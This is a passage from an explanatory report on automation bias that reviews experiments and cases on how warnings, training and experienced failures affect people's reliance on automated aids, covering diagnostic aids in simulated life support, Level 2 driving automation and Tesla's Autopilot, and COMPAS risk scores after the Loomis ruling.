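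| | Followed a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| | Necessary readings opened, in the longer sessions | 92.0% | 97.4% |

The largest difference is in the first row. Most of the students who were only warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. By the second such fault, they did almost as well as the students who had seen missed faults in training, so they seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the work as the others did from training.

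Both groups encountered a wrong diagnosis for the first time at the last fault, and they followed it equally often. Together with the 2006 result, this suggests that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have seen. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an aid. That is feasible for AFIRA, which can miss a fault or misdiagnose one, but much harder for a system that fails in many ways.

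Across all 88 students in the larger experiment, 20.4% of those who had only been warned followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen the aid fail. The difference was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from the short sessions. After twenty correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. Manzey and colleagues argue that the benefit lasts, because students who had seen a failure kept opening nearly all of the necessary readings for the whole two hours. This is good evidence of a lasting effect on checking, but the experiment was too small to show a lasting reduction in errors.

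None of these experiments included a group without a warning, so they show what seeing a failure adds to a warning but not what the warning did by itself. The warning may have helped a good deal, since the warned students in the longer sessions opened 92% of the necessary readings. These students had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test on it, so they were better prepared than most people who read a warning to act on doubts about the aid.

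### Looking without seeing

More checking alone would not solve the problem, because some people followed wrong advice even after opening every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, which Manzey and colleagues report in the same paper, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. So had 5 of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment.

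The researchers stopped the larger experiment for each person as soon as they had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the five people who had checked everything and still followed the aid, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. The fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had accepted it. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings.

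Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". People kept checking but stopped paying attention to what they found. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis might misremember the readings to fit it, so faulty recall is not conclusive evidence of this. Timing data from the earlier experiment make the explanation more convincing. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than usual, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right.

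This is one reason reducing complacency does not eliminate automation bias. A supervisor who looked only at the click logs would have judged these five people careful operators. An organisation could make the same mistake if it responds to a warning by requiring a check and recording that someone did it.

It is uncertain how often people look at information without taking it in. Bahner and colleagues found that about four in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked enough. Students in that experiment opened only about 60% of the relevant readings on average, so inattentive checking could not yet be the main problem for most of them.

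### Instructions, crews and accountability

The Berlin experiments built on American research in flight simulators. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid as well as the flight instruments. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded far less often than those who relied on instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

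In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some participants training about automation bias. The training made people less likely to follow wrong directions from the aid, but no less likely to miss events that the aid had failed to report. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, perhaps because each member could still rely on the aid.

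Accountability looked more promising. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students showed less automation bias. Unlike a warning, accountability gives people a reason to check the automation, because someone will ask them about the result.

Accountability may not add much for people who already answer for their work. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable to the experimenters had no detectable effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An airline therefore cannot assume that telling other pilots to feel accountable would have the same result.

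In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

That last conclusion is right if "prevented" means eliminated. But training had already reduced one kind of error in the crew experiment, and Manzey's later experiment found fewer errors after a single failure. The review is therefore not a good reason for training managers to give up on training.

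Experience on the job does not seem to eliminate the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40, but readers can't learn from wrong advice if they never find out it was wrong. In AutoCAMS, an operator who orders the wrong repair soon finds out because the light stays red.

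### Why a failure might teach more than a warning

An operator who is told a system's overall failure rate still doesn't know which diagnosis to doubt or which reading would expose the error. When she encounters a failure and works out what went wrong, she learns where she should have looked, and she can look there next time without thinking about failure rates.

Two of the Berlin findings fit this explanation. First, people became more watchful only about the function that had failed, whereas a general loss of confidence should have made them more watchful about everything. Second, in the larger experiment, the students' trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure, but their checking stayed just as thorough while their trust slowly recovered.

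Manzey and colleagues also expected operators to check an aid less as it kept succeeding. Each time the aid is right, the operator's check proves unnecessary, so she checks a little less next time, and if nothing goes wrong, she learns that this is safe. This would explain why a warning's effect fades when a system is reliable, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. But the larger experiment did not find the expected decline. Students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had seen five. Two hours may be too short to develop habits that form over months at work.

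There are other possible explanations for the benefit of seeing a failure. In the missed-fault experiment, students who saw failures in training also practised catching them and received feedback, so practice may have helped them more than the shock of seeing the aid fail. Students whose aid failed at the first fault may also have guessed that the researchers had arranged more failures, and a real operator would have no such reason to expect another. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a group that practised finding errors in examples without seeing its own aid fail.

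### When a failure lowers trust too far

Showing people a failure could also discourage them from using a good system. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) is the usual evidence for this objection. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. They expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even an aid that performed well. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error too much weight.

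Trust can recover, but slowly. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure, and even then students trusted the aid less than those who had not seen it fail. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

Whether twenty is too many depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand. As an invented example, suppose she thinks an aid is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). A failure is six times as likely from the poor aid (30% against 5%), so after one failure the odds are six to one that she has the poor one. Each correct diagnosis then multiplies the odds in favour of the good aid by 95/70, or about 1.36, so after six in a row she should think the aid at least as likely to be good as poor. If the two accuracies were 99% and 90%, she would need 25.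 Slow recovery can therefore be reasonable when the operator is deciding between a very good aid and a fairly good one, because both are usually right and each success is only weak evidence that she has the better one.

A fall in trust also does less harm when people can check the automation's answers. The students who had seen AFIRA fail responded by opening more readings, without taking measurably longer over each diagnosis. The readings let them doubt a correct diagnosis and still accept it a few seconds later, whereas people in Dzindolet's task had only the photograph to judge from. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two results, although the tasks also differed in other ways and no experiment has compared them directly.

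Dzindolet and colleagues restored trust by explaining why the aid might make mistakes. People who received the explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation can make an error seem like a harmless exception, and a user who thinks she understands a system's mistakes may feel she no longer needs to look for them. An employer who explains failures to reassure staff could therefore bring back the over-reliance that the failures had reduced. Explaining how to recognise a doubtful case would be safer, because the user would know when to check the aid and could trust it on other cases.

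## Drivers who knew the limits of their cars

Many new cars can steer and brake on a main road with the driver supervising. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front, while lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, explain that the two together count as Level 2 on the five-level scale of driving automation from SAE, an engineering body. At Level 2, the driver has to keep monitoring the system and take over when it reaches a limit.

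The car sometimes alerts the driver that it is handing back control, for instance in a sharp bend, but it cannot warn of an obstacle that its sensors have not detected. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a silent failure, where the system does not work as intended, from a declared limit, which the manufacturer knows about and often describes in the manual. Drivers can learn the declared limits in advance, which they cannot do for a particular silent failure, but they may not act on what they have learned.

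### An obstacle the car would not brake for

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 drivers through three experiments on a test track. In two of these, 76 drivers spent half an hour in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, and then met an obstacle that they had to avoid themselves. (A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz.)

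Sixteen of these drivers had read instructions, and the other 60 had received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told them that they had to supervise continuously, as in normal driving, and that they could steer or brake at any time. The researchers also gave examples of situations where the driver would have to step in, including potholes and objects in the lane.

Drivers who looked away from the road for too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument display, such as "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road". If they ignored it, the next reminder added a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

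The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes it came over a crest, and either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy of a stationary car became visible in the lane about 200 metres ahead. The car in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about three seconds from it. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Pipkorn and colleagues, who re-analysed the videos, give the numbers for each group.

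| | Hit the dummy car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Could take hands off | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Neither keeping their hands on the wheel nor facing a car-sized obstacle detectably helped drivers. Classroom training did not solve the problem either. All 16 drivers with written instructions were in the bottom right-hand group, so at least 12 of the 60 with classroom training crashed.

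### Why looking at the road was not enough

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object, a bag or a car, but did not understand that they had to do something about it. Victor and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of expectation. In interviews or questionnaires after the drive, 95% of these drivers said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

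The timing of their reactions supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching it, but the high-trust drivers were slower to act. The median low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before the obstacle and the median high-trust driver 1.10 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

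Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge danger partly by how fast an object grows in their field of view. A driver in an ordinary car brakes when the object grows faster than she expected. If she thinks the car is about to brake by itself, she will tolerate more growth before she acts. She is worse off than the students who supervised the simulated life-support system, because they could check a reading before they accepted a diagnosis. She can only find out whether the car will brake by waiting, and by then she may have no room left to steer.

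Attention earlier in the drive still mattered. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A driver who has been glancing around for half an hour may be looking at the road at the critical moment without following what is happening. Expectation and attention are hard to separate because a driver who expects the car to cope has less reason to watch.

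The link between trust and crashing is also less certain than it looks. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, but the researchers asked about trust afterwards. Someone who has just driven into a dummy car may say she trusted the automation to explain what she did. Drivers also knew they were in a study on a closed track with a test leader in the back, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

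As in the Berlin experiments, every driver was instructed, so the instructions may have prevented some crashes. They did not prevent all of them, even though the examples included objects in the lane. Stopping some drivers just before the crest and asking what the car would do about an object in the lane would have helped to show why. Drivers who answered wrongly would have forgotten the instruction or never believed it, while those who answered correctly and then crashed would have failed to apply it.

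### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Half an hour of faultless driving had given the Swedish drivers evidence against what they had been told. The psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems studied this conflict over a longer period in an experiment published in 2013. Fifty-one people read one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control, then used it in a driving simulator. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Each group had 17 people, who drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

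Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports on the drivers' trust and attention. To measure attention, he gave drivers a visual side task and recorded how often they completed it. A driver who expects trouble should do less of the side task and watch the road more.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the system's limits |
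|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the side task when a limit came up, from the start |
| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after meeting a limit once |
| With problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Already reduced by the second drive |

Drivers given the correct description met the same problems as those given the idealised one, but their trust kept rising. The thesis concludes that failures do not lower trust if people know about them beforehand. This adds to the finding that people lose trust in a good aid after seeing it err. A failure the driver has read about confirms her understanding of the system, while an unexpected one suggests there may be others nobody has mentioned.

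The correct description also changed what drivers did, which matters more than their trust scores. Drivers who received it were ready for a limit the first time it came up. Drivers given the idealised description had to experience the limit before they were ready for it, and on a real road that first experience may end in a crash.

But limits that drivers had read about and never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. In a study on real roads, fifteen people who were new to this kind of cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Over the same period, as in the simulator, limits that they had not experienced tended to fade from their understanding.

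Forgetting was an improvement for the group whose description included problems that did not exist. But a driver cannot tell a nonexistent limit from a rare one. Suppose that a system fails to detect an obstacle once every 10,000 km on average. A driver has less than a 2% chance of meeting this limit in her first 185 km. Nearly all drivers would therefore settle on a level of trust without having seen it, and they would be forgetting the description just as they came to rely on the car.

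For this reason, distance driven is a poor measure of experience. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should count the different situations in which a driver has seen the system work. A driver who has used the system for thousands of kilometres, but only on wide motorway curves, has no experience of how it handles faded road markings.

The thesis recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits, perhaps on the dashboard. It also concludes that the more information drivers get, the better in the long run, because even exaggerated descriptions lowered trust only at first. The results support the reminders better than this conclusion, although the experiment did not test reminders. By the second drive, the extra warnings were already having less effect on attention, so they gave little lasting protection, though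 they also did little lasting harm. The Swedish drivers got reminders about where to look and where to put their hands. A message that the car may not brake for a stationary object would have addressed the mistake they made.

### Displays that show when a limit is near

A car can sometimes give this kind of message at the right moment. Monsaingeon and colleagues tested a display that indicated how close the automation was to its limits, combined with sounds and with signals through the steering wheel. Lane centring, for example, can handle only a certain sideways acceleration in a bend. This acceleration is the square of the car's speed divided by the radius of the bend:

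a = v² / r

A car with a map can calculate before it reaches a bend whether its system can steer through it. If the system is limited to a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it can steer through a bend with a radius of 150 metres at up to about 76 km/h. If the car is approaching at 90 km/h, the display can show that the driver will soon have to steer.

Forty volunteers used either this interface or a basic visual one in a simulator over three weeks. They met sharp bends, worn-away lane markings, traffic jams and fog. The new interface improved drivers' knowledge of what the automation could do and, in some situations, their attention to it. But knowing more did not necessarily make them drive better when they had to take over. The interface also raised trust, as Monsaingeon and colleagues had hoped, but higher trust is an improvement only if drivers had trusted the system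 too little before.

The researchers accepted only volunteers with a positive attitude to automation, and all of them learned beforehand how the system worked. Less willing or less prepared drivers might respond differently. More fundamentally, a display can warn only of limits that the car can predict. The car can calculate that a bend is too sharp, and it may be able to detect that fog is blocking a sensor, but it cannot warn the driver about a garbage bag that it has failed to detect. The driver has to remember without help that the car can miss such obstacles, and she may forget this after months of uneventful driving.

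### Autopilot's manual and Autopilot's name

Unlike the Swedish researchers, who gave their drivers a consistent message, Tesla gave its customers two conflicting ones. In the owner's manual, it told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time, but it called the system Autopilot. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, Autopilot matches the speed of traffic and helps to steer within a marked lane. A more capable system, which Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability", also responds to traffic lights and stop signs, but both systems need a supervising driver.

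From May 2021, Tesla's marketing claimed more than the names of its systems implied. It said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to a statement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reprinted in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. The DMV says the cars could not do this then and still cannot.

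Ordinary driving gives a driver little evidence about whether the manual or the system's name is right. A hundred safe trips are consistent with a system that rarely needs supervision and with one that never does. The driver may have read the manual once, but she sees the name whenever she uses the system. By the time a rare limit comes up, months of seeing the name and driving safely have made the manual less convincing.

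The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, including collisions with stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA believed that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged and prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States with the system. It sent them a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed these checks would temporarily lose the use of automatic steering.

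In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. The regulator also criticised the name Autopilot because it could lead drivers to overestimate what the system could do. Later crashes do not prove that the update failed, because it was unlikely to prevent all of them. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads.

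The experiments suggest that more prominent alerts should help drivers who are looking at their phones, but should help less when drivers are already watching the road and waiting for the car to brake. The Swedish reminders kept drivers' eyes on the obstacle, yet 28% of the drivers still hit it. Losing access to the system may work better than an alert alone. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to put their hands on the wheel. Drivers under this rule were more successful at stepping in when the car drifted out of its lane.

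Alerts also have to be accurate. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla drivers. One said that Autopilot's alert to hold the wheel appears "even though your hands are on the wheel". Another had a hand resting on the wheel, but the system shut off because it registered no pressure. Drivers who often get false alerts will probably learn to clear them by tugging the wheel without looking up.

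### A verdict in Florida and a change of name

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. At the trial, McGee said he had trusted the technology too much and believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla blamed McGee and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control.

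On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. How far a warning should protect a company from liability is a separate question from what drivers believe. By his account, McGee expected the car to act, as the Swedish drivers did. Unlike them, he had taken his eyes off the road, and his expectation may be part of the reason he felt able to look away.

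Neither the verdict nor California's proceedings, which were about advertising, establish how the name Autopilot affects drivers in general. The DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. Tesla then changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept the name Autopilot, which an administrative law judge found misleading after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

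The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing in California, so neither suspension would apply (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

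Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval for the system. In the United States, Tesla still sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

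Beggiato and Krems's experiment gives some reason to expect a more accurate name to help. An idealised description left drivers unprepared for the first problem they met, and a name like "Full Self-Driving" is a very short idealised description. But nobody had told the Swedish drivers that their Volvo could drive itself unsupervised, and more than a quarter of them still waited for it to brake. A new name would remove one source of that expectation, but drivers would still have seen the car cope with everything so far. Comparing European and American crash rates would not isolate the effect of the name, because the roads and the rules also differ. A better test would give drivers the same car and the same instructions under different names, and measure whether they respond in time to a bag in the road.

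## The court-ordered warning on criminal risk scores

In many American courts, judges can see a computer program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such an estimate at sentencing, provided it comes with a written warning. A judge has time to read a warning and think about it, unlike a driver approaching an obstacle. Researchers have since tested parts of the warning on members of the public and found little benefit.

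### The sentence that led to the warning

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, Judge Scott Horne received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It gives separate ratings for the period before trial, for crime in general and for violent crime, and all three of Loomis's ratings were high.

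The report already contained a warning from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged Judge Horne to use the scores in choosing a sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

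Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret, that a score derived from data about other people denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history that went into the score, and it held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

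The court upheld the sentence partly because Horne had known about the department's warning. It also accepted his later statement that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without the score. Neither point is strong evidence that the score had no effect. Horne cited the score when he ruled out probation, a decision about whether to imprison Loomis, despite the report's instruction not to use it for that purpose. And a judge who has seen a score cannot check what he would have decided without it.

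### What the court told judges

The court set limits on how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must list the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

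- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as having a higher risk of reoffending.
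- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of how well it works for Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These cautions amount to a general warning, because the same text accompanies every score and gives no figure for how often COMPAS is wrong. Only the caution about minority offenders identifies both a type of case in which the score may be wrong and the direction of the error. That caution was vaguer than the evidence behind it. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the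 court said it was in no position to judge the research. A judge who reads only that some studies "have raised questions" cannot tell whether to discount a black defendant's score heavily, slightly or not at all.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* gave three reasons to doubt that the advisement would make judges sceptical: the court had not told judges how strong the criticisms of COMPAS were, judges lacked the means to evaluate such a tool themselves, and they were under pressure to use it. Katherine Freeman, in a law-journal article on the case, criticised the court for offering "only a series of warning labels". The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), said that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". If Citron is right, a warning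 could make a judge doubt the score without changing the sentence.

Two justices wrote separately about how judges should apply the ruling. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to apply, since a judge who adds a year to a sentence because of a score has relied on it to some extent. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant, which would have made the cautions harder to skim. She also thought the court did not understand COMPAS well enough. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked how the program worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

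### The first test of the warning

The court cited no evidence that its advisement would change decisions. In 2019, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo published an experiment on the question. They recruited 225 people in the United States through an online job site and showed each one short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. Participants earned a bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

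One group of 75 saw only the profiles, which gave the defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Another group of 75 also saw the COMPAS score. The remaining 75 saw the score with one of the court's five cautions, the one about minority offenders.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and caution | 53.5% |

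None of the differences was statistically significant. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, so people who saw its scores would have been more accurate if they had copied them. Because COMPAS is usually right and there were only two possible answers, a warning that made people follow its advice less often, whether the advice was right or wrong, would have lowered their accuracy.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Judging by the reported p-value, the caution could plausibly have changed the accuracy of people who saw the score by anything from a drop of about one percentage point to a rise of about six. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure of this caution's effect. Someone who took the caution seriously would have lowered her ratings of black defendants and left the others alone, so comparing ratings of black and white defendants with the same score would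 have been a more direct test.

The participants' comments suggest that few of them used the caution. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked how they had taken the scores into account, some said they had ignored the scores. Others said they had relied on them heavily, used them as a starting point or used them to confirm their own view. Nobody mentioned the caution. Participants may have skimmed it, as people often do with disclaimers, or read it and seen no way to apply it.

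### Why a number is hard to discount

People who start from a score may stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In one of their experiments, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who spun 65 guessed 45%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people begin at the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

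In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo tested whether COMPAS scores could anchor people's own ratings. They lowered every defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Both groups rated the same 40 defendants. The mean rating was 3.88 in the group shown the lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown the raised ones.

The anchoring index measures this effect by dividing the difference between the groups' average answers by the difference between the numbers they saw. It is 0% if people ignore the number and 100% if their answers shift by as much as the number does. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average of about 57%. Their two group means differ by 2.08 points, and the scores on display differed by at most six, so the means alone show only that the index was at least about 35%, which is still a large effect.

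Some of this movement was reasonable. The participants could not have known that the scores were false, and a genuine COMPAS score contains some information about risk, so it makes sense to raise an estimate somewhat on seeing a higher score. Experiments with random numbers are better evidence of a bias. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges throw a pair of loaded dice and then choose a prison sentence for a shoplifter. The judges gave an average of five months after a low throw and eight after a high one. They had thrown the dice themselves, so they had every reason to know that the number was irrelevant. A written warning is unlikely to discredit a COMPAS score more thoroughly than throwing the dice discredited that number.

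A caution also gives the judge no rating to use instead of the score. Suppose she would have rated a defendant's risk at 4, but the report gives it as 8. She reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants, lowers her rating to 7, and feels she has allowed for the problem. To correct it fully, she would need to know how far to lower the score, or to have written down her own rating before she saw it. Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment did not include a caution, so it did not measure how much of the anchoring one would have removed.

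### Stronger warnings and people with jury experience

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

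These participants evidently took in the warnings, since their estimates changed. But a small change in an estimate will seldom reverse a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, and a warning lowers all her estimates by five percentage points. Her decision changes only for defendants whose risk she would otherwise have put between 50% and 55%.

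Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried to make the warnings work better by putting them in plain language and telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were, but the results were essentially the same. In the main version, participants made a first decision before seeing the prediction. When the researchers removed that step, the court's warnings still did not affect bail decisions. Including more cases of violent crime did not help either.

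The researchers then told participants how the cases had turned out and rewarded them for correct answers. The effect was small and became clearly significant only when they also added strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the machine's advice less often, but the reduction was greater when the advice was closer to the truth.

An earlier experiment suggests what a more useful warning might contain. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, built a program similar to COMPAS and had lay people predict reoffending in fifty Broward County cases, first alone and then with the program's prediction. With every prediction, participants read that the program was right for 68% of defendants. It predicted that 18 of the fifty would reoffend, whereas 24 did, and three-quarters of its errors were defendants whom it had wrongly expected to stay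 out of trouble. These figures imply the following error rates:

| The program's prediction | Cases | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Will not reoffend | 32 | 9 (28%) |

The program's "will not reoffend" predictions therefore deserved more doubt than its "will reoffend" predictions, at least in this small set. Yet its advice moved people mainly towards predicting that defendants would not reoffend. The 68% figure could not show them which predictions to doubt more, because it was the same for both kinds. A specific warning on the "will not reoffend" predictions might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

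Paying participants to follow the program was the only tested change that reliably made them follow it more often. Telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not have this effect, and neither did paying them for correct predictions.

### What judges do with scores in court

All the participants in these tests of warnings were lay people reading a few lines about each defendant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people because judges differ in their experience, local rules and attitudes to jailing people, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the advice. Unlike these participants, a judge reads a long report, hears from both lawyers and has to explain her decision, all of which could make her more likely to act on a caution. But she will also see the same five cautions in report after report, and may stop reading them.

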